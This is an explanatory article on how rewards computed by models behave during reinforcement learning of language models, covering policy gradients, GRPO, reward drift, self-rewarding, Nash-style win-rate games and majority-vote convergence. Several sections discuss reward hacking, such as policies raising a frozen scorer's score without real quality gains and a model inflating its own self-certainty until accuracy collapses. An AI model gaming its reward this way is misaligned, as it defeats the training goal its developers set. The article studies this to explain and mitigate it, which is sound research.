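# Frozen and recomputed rewards in reinforcement learning from model feedback

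## How a model's predictions become a reward, and how that reward changes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In textbook problems, the reward follows a fixed rule. For example, the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models from human feedback, describes a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. No comparable rule exists for a helpful answer or a good short story, so developers have a model predict how good each output is and use that prediction as the reward.

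Unlike a rule, the model that computes the reward (the scorer) can change during a training run. Developers can keep the scorer fixed, which gives a frozen reward, or let it change and compute rewards afresh as training goes on, which gives a recomputed reward. With a recomputed reward, the training target changes, sometimes because of the training itself.

### Policy, reward and update

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general setting, in which an agent observes a state, picks an action according to its policy, and receives a reward and a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards over all steps, often with later rewards counting for less, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Language models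 usually need only a simple case, in which the prompt is the state, the complete reply is the action, and one score covers the whole reply, so the return equals the reward.

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all possible replies. Its slope with respect to the policy's parameters, the policy gradient, is

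∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes reply y more likely, and the reward R scales the step in that direction. The formula is an average over the policy's own replies, so the training program can estimate it by sampling replies and scoring them. The derivation treats R as independent of the policy's parameters. When the policy scores its own replies, R depends on those parameters, and the usual update omits the term for how R changes with them.

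Raw rewards make a noisy guide. If every reply scores between 80 and 90, the formula pushes all of them up, the poor ones almost as hard as the good ones. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts the noise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts. It samples a group of G replies to one prompt and gives each reply the group-relative advantage

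Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

A positive advantage makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from that group. Many runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually a copy saved before training began.

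### What can act as the scorer

- A reward model learns from human comparisons. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), and training fits the scores R₁ and R₂ to the choices people made.
- A language-model judge reads the reply, often alongside a written list of criteria (a rubric), and returns a score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write this reward as a weighted sum of one score per criterion.
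- The policy's own confidence can serve as the reward. Self-certainty is the average divergence of the policy's next-token predictions from a uniform distribution, so it is high when the policy puts most of its probability on a few continuations.
- A majority-vote reward gives 1 to an answer that matches the most common answer among the policy's samples, and 0 to any other.
- A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions. Its reward predictor can replace the real reward while an agent practises in simulation, and its prediction error can act as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

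A model can improve when it is trained to increase its own confidence or to agree with its own most common answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested both rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with the confidence reward, called self-certainty, and to 63.6% with the most-common-answer reward. Training against the correct answers also gave 63.6%. So on problems the model can already partly solve, these rewards carry information about correctness.

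The phrase "model-based reinforcement learning" usually refers only to methods that use a world model. Kaufmann and colleagues use it in that sense, for methods that learn the environment's transition and reward functions. Training a chatbot against a reward model mostly uses algorithms that are model-free in this sense, because they don't predict the environment's next state, but the reward is still a model's prediction. The subject here is any reward predicted by a model, whatever algorithm uses it.

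### Three model versions in one update

*DORA* (2026), which describes a large-scale training system, divides each step of reinforcement learning into sampling replies, computing rewards and training the model. Each stage can use different weights, so one version of the model may generate a reply, a second may score it and a third may be trained on it.

Even in simple set-ups, the policy being trained can differ from the policy that generated the replies. According to the RLHF Book, a common practice is to take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and the first step already changes the policy. The gap grows in asynchronous systems, where some machines generate replies continuously while others train. In an example from *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), the batch that updates version 8 of the policy contains groups of replies generated by versions 5 and 7. *Where Does Staleness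 Accumulate?* (2026) notes that several versions can each generate part of a single long reply, because the weights may change during generation. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) separates two measures of the gap: policy lag is the number of updates made since the version that generated the reply, and policy drift is how far the token probabilities have moved from that version's. Because lag doesn't account for the size of the updates, five small ones can matter less than one large one.

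Standard algorithms correct for an outdated writer. They multiply each advantage by the ratio of the learner's probability for the output to the writer's, and they limit that ratio's effect on the update.

This correction doesn't fix rewards from an outdated scorer, because the probability ratio depends on how likely a reply was, not on how good it was. Suppose the policy scores its own replies as it writes them, as it might with self-certainty. The batch used to train version 8 then contains some rewards from version 5 and some from version 7, which differ from those version 8 would have given. *FlashREINFORCE* stores the original sampling probability with every reply because recomputing it later may give a different number. Anyone using a scorer that changes has the same reason to store its version with each reward, if only to identify which rewards to relabel, meaning replace with the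 current scorer's.

### Reward drift and where it comes from

Reward drift is a change during training in the reward given to the same output for the same input. The definition is deliberately narrow because much else changes during a run. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for data streams between real drift, where the correct label for a given input changes, and virtual drift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Reward drift is real drift with the reward in place of the label. A policy that starts to write longer replies produces virtual drift.

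Virtual drift can disrupt training even when the reward is fixed. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied runs with a fixed prompt set and a fixed program that checks answers. The data that the policy learned from still shifted, because when a policy always solves or always fails a prompt, all its replies to that prompt get the same reward and the prompt drops out of the update. To isolate the effect of this shift, they collected the successful replies from a run and trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the copy trained in the original order ended at 23.2% accuracy, on average 7.9 points below the best level it had reached on each problem. The shuffled copy ended at 26.0%, 3.6 points below its best levels. Fluctuating or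 falling performance is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the reward has changed.

The most obvious cause of reward drift is a change in the scorer's weights. This happens when developers retrain a reward model, and at every update when the policy is its own scorer. A change in the rubric can also cause drift. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, a system with a frozen judge and an evolving rubric, in which a vague criterion about mathematical accuracy turned into a demand for one specific answer, 144. This changed the reward even though the judge's weights stayed the same. Shan and Shao also attribute what they call semantic drift to shifts in the policy's outputs and to outputs that meet a criterion's wording but not its intent. Neither counts as reward drift under the definition used here, because a fixed judge with a fixed rubric would still give an old reply its old score.

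Some rewards depend on a comparison set, and these can drift while every scoring rule stays fixed. Take four sampled answers to an arithmetic problem: 12, 12, 12 and 15. The majority-vote reward for 15 is 0. A few hundred updates later the policy might produce 15, 15, 15 and 12, and the same answer earns 1. Scorers that compare each reply with the others in its group behave in the same way. (The group-relative advantage always depends on the rest of the group, even with a frozen reward. A reply that beat the average early in training may fall below it once the others improve, and that is ordinary progress.)

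Human preferences also change, as when people tire of a style or tighten a policy on what is acceptable. Such a change affects the reward only when someone collects new judgments and updates the scorer. Until then, the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, stays fixed while the true reward, which is the quality that score stands for, diverges from it.

Shen and colleagues call the forgetting in their runs endogenous because the training itself causes it. Reward drift can be classified in the same way. It is endogenous when the scorer is a copy of the policy, when it learns from the policy's outputs, or when the policy supplies the comparison set. It is exogenous when a vendor updates the judge behind an interface, when a team swaps one judge for another, or when public taste shifts. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), on training with a safety judge called Jev, calls for fresh validation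 whenever the judge is updated or replaced. A swap can matter a good deal. On test items about refusals where Jev was uncertain, the alternative judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, was right only 27 to 37% of the time. Endogenous drift is harder to reason about because it can form a loop in which the policy changes the scorer and the changed scorer then changes the policy.

### Scale drift and ranking drift

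Not all drift affects training. Suppose a scorer gives four answers, A to D, scores of 9, 6, 5 and 2. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. The table shows what happens to the advantages when the scorer changes.

| Change in the scorer | Scores of A, B, C, D | Group-relative advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 6, 5, 2 | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
| Adds 3 to every score | 12, 9, 8, 5 | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
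| Multiplies every score by 10 | 90, 60, 50, 20 | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
| Swaps B and C | 9, 5, 6, 2 | 1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1.4 |
| Keeps the order, changes the gaps | 9, 4, 3, 2 | 1.67, −0.19, −0.56, −0.93 |

Scale drift, which means adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number, has no effect on the normalized reward (r − μ)/σ. *ViRA* (2026) and *MO-GRPO* (2025) both prove this. If every reward r becomes ar + b with a above zero, the mean μ becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so (r − μ)/σ does not change. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested four such transformations on stored groups of replies and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. This helps when retraining a reward model, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so two equally good reward models can give scores at quite different levels.

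Ranking drift does change the update. When B and C swap places, their scores move by only one point, but training now discourages B and encourages C. The update can also change when the ranking stays the same, as in the last row of the table, where B falls below the mean and training discourages it.

The advantages are immune to scale drift only if the same a and b apply to the whole group. If a scorer changes after scoring half the replies to a prompt, the advantages can change even if only the scorer's level has moved. Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the spread, so a tenfold rise in the scores makes the advantages ten times as large. The KL penalty does not grow with them, so the policy can move further from the reference policy. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that rescaling the reward part does not rescale the full objective.

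Scale drift is riskier when several rewards are added together. Suppose answer A scores 3 for quality and 1 for brevity, while answer B scores 1 for quality and 2 for brevity. A wins by 4 to 3. If the brevity scorer drifts to three times its old scale, B wins by 7 to 6. *MO-GRPO* proves the general case, in which scale drift in one component becomes ranking drift in the total.

Dividing by the spread also magnifies small changes in groups that are nearly tied, so drift too small to notice in the average score can still influence an update. If four answers have equal scores and an update to the scorer lowers one of them by 0.01, that answer gets an advantage of about −1.7 and the others get about +0.6. A ten-point drop would give the same advantages. For a group of twelve, *ViRA* puts the lowered answer's advantage at −3.32, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers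 are right.

### What freezing costs and what recomputing costs

A frozen scorer becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it has to judge outputs unlike those it learned from. Its errors also stay fixed while the policy is optimized against it, so a long run can lead to reward hacking, in which outputs raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw this in clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used a reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline over five passes through the training data. With the method's corrective controller off, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat replies, fell by 9.35 points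 between the second and fifth passes with a smaller reward model and by 8.10 with a larger one. The larger model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty slows the policy's move away from familiar outputs, but it does not correct the scorer's mistakes.

A recomputed reward can adapt as the policy changes, but the policy then trains against a changing reward. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this makes the environment non-stationary, and suggest learning rates that do not shrink to zero. The reward curve also becomes harder to interpret, since a rise may come from better outputs or from a scorer that now gives similar outputs higher scores.

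The more serious danger is that the scorer comes to share the policy's mistakes. If 15 is the correct answer in the earlier example of 12, 12, 12 and 15, the majority-vote reward gives each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.58 and the correct one −1.73. Repeated updates push the policy towards answering 12 every time. All the rewards are then equal, so the signal can't correct the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same risk for scorers and policies that learn together, which can settle on shared shortcuts without outside grounding. It cites a system called URPO, in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable internal judge, and concludes that human preference data remains necessary.

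Some designs keep one part of the reward fixed and let another change. In the method of Baldo and colleagues, a language model periodically reads the policy's recent outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies those penalties to every new output. Training ran longer before quality declined, and the final results were better. These gains held even after the team retrained the reward model on those habits.

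## Working out what a recomputed reward optimises

With a frozen reward, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. The goal is less clear with a recomputed reward, because the policy may help to determine its own scores. The usual update may then follow the gradient of the expected reward, follow half of that gradient, or move the policy in a direction that doesn't change the expected reward. A short calculation shows which of these happens.

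### The term that the usual update leaves out

Suppose that the reward r_θ(y) depends on θ, the same parameters that define the policy π_θ. For a single prompt, the expected reward is

J(θ) = E[ r_θ(y) ] = Σ π_θ(y) r_θ(y)

A change in θ alters both factors in the sum, so the gradient has two terms:

∇J = E[ r_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇r_θ(y) ]

The first term of the gradient makes high-scoring replies more likely. The second raises the scores of the replies that the policy already gives. Most training programs apply a stop-gradient, which treats the reward as a constant when computing the update and so drops the second term. The resulting update is correct for a scorer frozen at that moment, but it leaves out how the update will change the scorer.

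The table shows this calculation for a policy that answers 12 with probability 0.75 and 15 with probability 0.25. These two answers are the only tokens, and the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each. The last two columns give each term's push on the logit for 12. For the win rate, we assume a judge who always prefers 15.

| Reward | Expected reward J | Term kept | Term dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
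| Log-probability of the reply | −0.562 | +0.206 | 0 |
| Probability of the same answer | 0.625 | +0.094 | +0.094 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.5 | −0.094 | +0.094 |
| Self-certainty | 0.144 | 0 | +0.250 |

So the dropped term can be zero, equal to the kept term, its exact opposite, or the entire gradient.

### Log-probability and agreement

If the reward is log π_θ(y), the dropped term is the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over the policy's own replies. That average equals the sum of ∇π_θ(y) over all replies, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The stop-gradient update is therefore the true gradient of J. Here J is the sum of π log π, which is the negative of the policy's entropy, so training reduces the variety of the replies until one reply has all the probability, whether or not it is correct.

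When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, accuracy and reply length both dropped sharply. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so short replies tend to score higher. They then divided the log-probability by the reply's length and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The replies grew too long, and performance again got worse. Dividing by length also makes the term that the usual update drops nonzero. It becomes the gradient of the average of 1/length, which favours short replies, so including it would have worked against the lengthening. The experiment does not show how much omitting it mattered.

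Now suppose the reward is the probability that the policy gives the same final answer again. If p(a) is the total probability of all replies ending in answer a, then J is the sum of p(a)², and its gradient is twice the sum of p(a)∇p(a). The kept and dropped terms each contribute half of this gradient, so the update points in the right direction but is half the correct size. A higher learning rate makes up the difference unless there is also a KL penalty, because halving the reward term doubles the penalty's relative weight.

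J reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always gives the same answer, right or wrong. Like the majority-vote reward, it reinforces whichever answer is already most likely.

### Self-certainty and the direct-loss experiment

Self-certainty behaves differently because it depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only on the token that the policy happened to pick. Zhao and colleagues compute it as

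self-certainty(y) = average over positions i of KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position i, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. In the one-token example, 12 and 15 both come from the same distribution, so both earn 0.144. Their advantages are zero, and the usual update does nothing. In a longer reply, an early token can lead to a passage where the policy is more or less confident, and the kept term rewards tokens that lead to confident passages.

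The dropped term acts directly on the token distributions. At each position, it pushes the logit of token k in proportion to pₖ − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. Tokens with probability above 1/V become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The policy can therefore raise its score without changing the text it generates. The score has no upper limit, because KL(U ‖ p) grows without bound as any token's probability approaches zero.

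Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when training pursues self-certainty directly, with negative self-certainty as the loss. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. With the same quantity as a reward in GRPO, training stayed stable and ended with better results. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, with the model inflating its own certainty. The formula above fits that explanation, since an ordinary loss computed on replies that the policy has already sampled would follow the dropped term alone. (A frozen copy of the scorer also led to collapse in their tests, but there the policy had learned to exploit fixed scores.)

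But the comparison does not isolate the stop-gradient, because GRPO also normalises the scores within each group and clips the updates, and no run combined both terms. Other results in the same paper make it unlikely that a stop-gradient is enough by itself. When the same GRPO method was used to reward low token entropy, another measure of confidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to produce the same character whatever the prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at about the same level with either reward, then declined steadily with low entropy but held its level with self-certainty. Training with self-certainty also collapsed severely on the 7-billion-parameter model under the original settings, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the system prompt, lower the learning rate and sample sixteen replies per problem before it ran smoothly.

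### Win rates turn training into a game

A judge that compares replies can supply a reward without giving absolute scores. Let r_θ(y) be the probability that the judge prefers y to a fresh reply from the current policy, with a tie counting as half. For any two replies, the probabilities that each beats the other add up to 1. The policy's average win rate against itself is therefore always 1/2, so the gradient of J is zero.

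The two terms cancel, so the policy would not train without the stop-gradient. The kept term trains the policy to beat its current version, while the dropped term makes the current version easier to beat. In the table, the dropped term favours 12, the answer the judge rates lower.

This also makes the average reward useless as a measure of progress. If each reply's reward is its win rate against the rest of its group, the group average is 0.5 however good or bad the replies are. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* scores replies in a similar way, using a frozen preference model, and the advantages it computes sum to zero in every group.

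Since J cannot describe what such a run is looking for, researchers turn to game theory. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the goal as the policy whose worst-case win rate is highest:

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a reply from π beats one from π′. If two players each choose a policy to maximise their probability of winning, one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players using π* is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by switching, so no other policy beats π* more than half the time.

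If one reply beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always give that reply. The game matters when preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The win rates are 0.45 for rock, 0.65 for paper and 0.40 for scissors, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common enough, scissors has the highest win rate, and later rock does. With very small steps, the policy circles around the equal mixture without getting closer to it. With larger steps, it spirals outwards.

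Circular preferences don't require anyone to be inconsistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who score three replies:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Reply B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Reply C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person has a clear ranking, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot reproduce all three majorities.

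Repeatedly retraining a reward model on the policy's latest replies can also approximate this game. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons between replies from π gives each of those replies the correct average win rate against π. If the model cannot represent the preferences exactly, its scores depend on which policy supplied the replies. Each retraining then changes the opponent that the scores measure replies against, even if human preferences have not changed.

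### Why averaging and regularisation help

In rock-paper-scissors, an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors is hard to beat even if the latest policy is always easy to beat. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train one policy against itself with a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average reward eventually matches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Because the policy plays itself, its average reward is always 1/2. No single policy could therefore have won much more than half the time against the whole sequence of policies, which means that none can beat the sequence's average by much, and the possible margin shrinks to zero as training continues.

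In a test with three options and circular preferences, their method found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a continuously updated reward model usually drove the policy to a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with circular preferences over where it finished. A finishing position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. The latest policy never settled, and the robot's finishing position kept moving round in full circles. Over the whole run, the finishing positions covered the circle as the equilibrium requires.

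The guarantee applies to the average of the policies. Using that average means keeping every policy and picking one at random for each task, which takes a lot of resources with large language models. The practical version of the method in Swamy and colleagues instead returns the single policy that did best on validation data. This is reasonable when there is a clear best answer, but when preferences are circular, the chosen policy can be as easy to beat as any other in the cycle. Their experiments covered control tasks and small choice problems, not language models.

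Regularisation makes the latest policy itself converge. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength τ, with μ as the reference policy. In rock-paper-scissors with an equal mixture as μ, the penalty lowers the score of whichever move has become too common, which pulls the policy inwards as it turns. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, also changes the opponent. The policy plays against a blend of itself and μ, proportional to π^(1−ητ) μ^(ητ), where η is the learning rate. They prove that the distance to the equilibrium satisfies

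KL(π*, π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_now) + 2η²

Each step shrinks the distance by the fraction ητ and adds an error of at most 2η². With a suitably falling learning rate, the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so there is no need to store old policies. But this is the distance to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which can be some way from the original equilibrium if the penalty is strong. If the penalty is weak, the bound is too loose to guarantee much. For the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used in their language-model experiments, the bound is still about 12.5 after ten thousand steps. The proof also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, which a neural network does not provide.

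### Do fixed comparison answers give a better target?

Another way to avoid a moving opponent is to keep the comparison answers fixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, a paper from August 2026, propose scoring each reply by how many "anchor" answers it beats:

r(y) = α × (number of anchors that y beats)

Here α is a scaling constant. They argue that if the anchors come from the current policy, every update improves both the replies and the anchors. A reply's score can then fall even though the reply is no worse, and the objective changes during training. If the anchors come from a fixed reference policy, ∇r is zero and the objective stays the same.

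The second half of the argument is correct, provided that the judge is also frozen. The first half needs a correction. Wang and colleagues write out the two-term gradient and treat the second term as a source of drift and instability, but when the anchors come from the current policy, the reward is the win-rate reward again and the second term exactly cancels the first. A stop-gradient update leaves out the second term anyway. The reward still changes from one step to the next, and how much that matters depends on the preferences.

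Suppose that every reply has a single underlying quality and that better replies are more likely to win. Stronger anchors then lower every reply's expected score and change the gaps between scores, but they don't change the ranking. The group-relative advantage removes any drop that is the same for the whole group. If preferences are circular, changing the anchors can change the ranking. Fixed anchors prevent this, but the policy then learns the best response to those particular anchors. For example, if the anchors all play rock, the policy learns to play paper every time, which loses to scissors.

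Fixed anchors also become less informative as the policy improves. If two replies have Bradley–Terry scores of 0 and 1 and every anchor scores 0, the replies beat an anchor 50% and 73% of the time. If training raises both replies by 4 points, those figures become 98.2% and 99.3%. With eight anchors and independent judgments, both replies then beat all eight anchors about 82% of the time, and when they do, they earn the same reward even though one is better. Anchors from the current policy would have improved too, so they would still separate the two replies.

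In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues compared fixed anchors with a version in which the policy's own sampled replies compete against one another. Without repeated voting by the judge, fixed anchors did better in 25 of 30 comparisons across two policy models, five benchmarks and several training set-ups, usually by less than two points. On AlpacaEval 2, in runs where the policy reasoned before answering, they scored 39.4% against 38.7% with the larger judge, but 35.8% against 36.4% with the smaller one. Training with fixed anchors took 10.6 hours instead of 13.2.

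These results don't show that a stationary objective was the reason. One version compared each reply with eight fixed anchors, and the other compared it with seven competitors that were new each time. No run changed only the policy that supplied the comparisons while keeping their number and handling the same. Wang and colleagues also selected the best checkpoint on a validation set, which can hide instability late in training.

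An earlier experiment by Munos and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a fixed opponent in one run and the current policy as the opponent in another. A large language model judged the results and preferred the self-play model's summaries to the fixed-opponent model's 78.9% of the time. The self-play model also beat the fixed opponent more often (98.3% of the time) than the model trained to beat it did (94.3%). This may be because a model has little left to learn from an opponent it nearly always beats. The best results came from training against a blend of mostly the current policy and some of the starting policy. The best model trained this way won 59.2% of comparisons with the pure self-play model and 83.7% with the fixed-opponent model. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all these methods without tuning each one, and they caution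 against reading the results as a ranking.

### When the reward has to change

For some goals, no fixed reward will do. A robot exploring a building without a specific task might aim to visit every room equally often. If d(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s, the goal is to maximise the entropy

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

A fixed reward for each state cannot express this. The expected reward is then a weighted average of the states' rewards, so the best policy spends as much time as possible in the states with the highest reward. If all states have the same reward, every policy is equally good, including one that never leaves its first room.

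*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) solves the problem with a reward recomputed from the visits so far. The reward is the slope of the entropy with respect to d(s), which is −log d(s) − 1. The constant makes no difference, so the reward simplifies to −log d(s), which is higher for rarer states.

Suppose a policy can choose freely between two states and starts by visiting the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The rewards are 0.105 for the first state and 2.303 for the second. If these rewards stay frozen, the best policy goes to the second state every time. The average reward rises from 0.325 to 2.303, but the entropy falls from 0.325 to zero, so the policy explores less than it did at the start.

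With recomputed rewards, each new policy still visits only one state, but the favoured state changes. The next table shows the average visits of all the policies so far.

| Policies so far | Average visits | Recomputed rewards | Next policy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.105, 2.303 | second state |
| 2 | 0.450, 0.550 | 0.799, 0.598 | first state |
| 3 | 0.633, 0.367 | 0.457, 1.003 | second state |
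| 4 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.744, 0.644 | first state |
| 100 | 0.499, 0.501 | 0.695, 0.691 | first state |

The individual policies alternate forever, while their average approaches (0.5, 0.5). As with the win-rate game, the useful result is the mixture, not the latest policy. The mixture is easier to use here because a single policy can reproduce its visits by picking each action in each state as often as the mixture does there.

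Hazan and colleagues prove that their method gets within any chosen distance of the maximum. They add a small constant inside the logarithm, since −log d(s) would otherwise be infinite for a state the policy has never visited. The guarantee is very cautious, requiring about 340,000 rounds for two states and an error of 0.1, although the example above needs only two rounds. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) proves that several agents exploring in parallel can speed up this kind of method, with a factor of 1/N for N agents.

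This problem is a game too. For any visits d, the entropy equals the smallest value, over all possible rewards r, of

Σ d(s) r(s) + log Σ exp(−r(s))

and r(s) = −log d(s) attains that minimum. One player picks the policy to make the total large, and the other picks the reward to make it small. Zahavy and colleagues extended this view to a wide class of goals in *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021).

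The alternation happens because each policy responds fully to the latest reward, and small steps can avoid it. The reward −log d(s) is the log-probability reward with its sign reversed, so the dropped term is again zero and the stop-gradient update follows the true gradient of the entropy. In the two-state example, a policy that takes small enough steps and recomputes the reward after each one settles at an even split by itself.

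## Working out whether the training loop converges

In the two-state example, a policy that takes small enough steps settles at an even split, which is also the best policy. Other loops never settle, and some settle quickly on the wrong policy. So it helps to check separately whether a loop settles and whether the policy it settles on is good, since most convergence proofs cover only the first.

### Convergence to the initial majority answer

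In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that, under two assumptions, a policy trained with the majority-vote reward converges to giving its initial majority answer every time. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means nobody supplies the correct answers.

The proof starts from a frozen reward. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy then multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, replies that end in the majority answer get the factor e^(1/β) and all others get a factor of 1. If the majority answer has probability p under the reference policy, its new probability is

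p_next = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and p = 0.40, the probability rises to 0.644, then 0.831, then 0.931. The gap to 1 is multiplied by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41 in these rounds, and the factor approaches e^(−1), about 0.37, in later ones. The convergence is geometric because each late round removes about the same fraction of the remaining gap.

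The theorem's rate of e^(−1/β) holds only if every update reaches the best policy, as He and colleagues explain in their proof. A real update covers only part of that distance. If it covers a fraction η, the factor in late rounds is 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which is 0.94 in the example when η = 0.1.

The theorem's main statement requires only that p rise with each update. That isn't enough, because p could go 0.40, 0.45, 0.475 and so on, rising forever without passing 0.50. The proof uses a stronger condition, that η never falls below some positive minimum.

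The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is less likely to hold with few samples. Suppose a policy answers 12 with probability 0.55 and 15 with probability 0.45. With seven samples, 15 wins the vote 39% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001 samples. If 15 wins a few early votes, it could stay ahead permanently, so a run with few samples may converge to an answer that was not initially the most likely. Both assumptions held when He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per update, but the team normally uses eight samples.

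The final accuracy depends on the starting model. If the theorem applies to each prompt separately, the final accuracy is the share of prompts on which the starting model's majority answer is correct. For example, suppose there are ten prompts. On six of them, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and is the majority answer. On the other four, the correct answer has probability 0.20 and is not the majority answer. Training then raises average accuracy from 32% to 60%, but lowers accuracy on those four prompts from 20% to zero.

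### Fixed and refreshed reference policies

In the derivation by He and colleagues, the probability rises from 0.644 to 0.831 to 0.931 because each round uses the current policy as its reference. If the reference stays fixed at the starting model, the optimum is 0.644 in every round, and further training cannot raise the probability above it. The reward still favours the majority answer, but at that point the KL penalty balances it.

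A fixed reference does little to constrain the policy if the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000, and the optimum is 0.9999. With a refreshed reference, even a strong penalty limits only how far the policy moves in each round, not in total. Judging a run therefore requires knowing both β and how often the reference changes.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also refresh the reference every round, but their reward is the log-probability of the reply. The exact update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. With β = 1, three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 move to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18 after one round, and to 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09 after two. The order never changes, so a wrong answer that starts as the most probable remains the most probable.

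They prove that the influence of the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But a "poor" start here means an unconfident one. They measure it by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets the best possible value, 1. Their bound on the chance that the final model lacks confidence is proportional to

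1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((K−1)/2)

where n is the number of samples per round, K is the number of rounds, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. Since c also covers the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term can never be larger than the first. By this formula, extra rounds can at most halve the bound, which is a much weaker benefit than "exponential decay" suggests.

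### Why stored and recomputed labels can differ

If the majority answer never changes, a label stored at the start of training is identical to one recomputed later. The theorem about majority votes then predicts the same result for stored and recomputed labels, so it can't explain why they behave differently in an experiment.

It can't explain a full collapse either. In the limit, the share of rewards that agree with the correct answers should equal the share of prompts whose initial majority answer was correct. In the longer runs by He and colleagues, agreement fell below 1%, so majority answers that had been correct must have changed.

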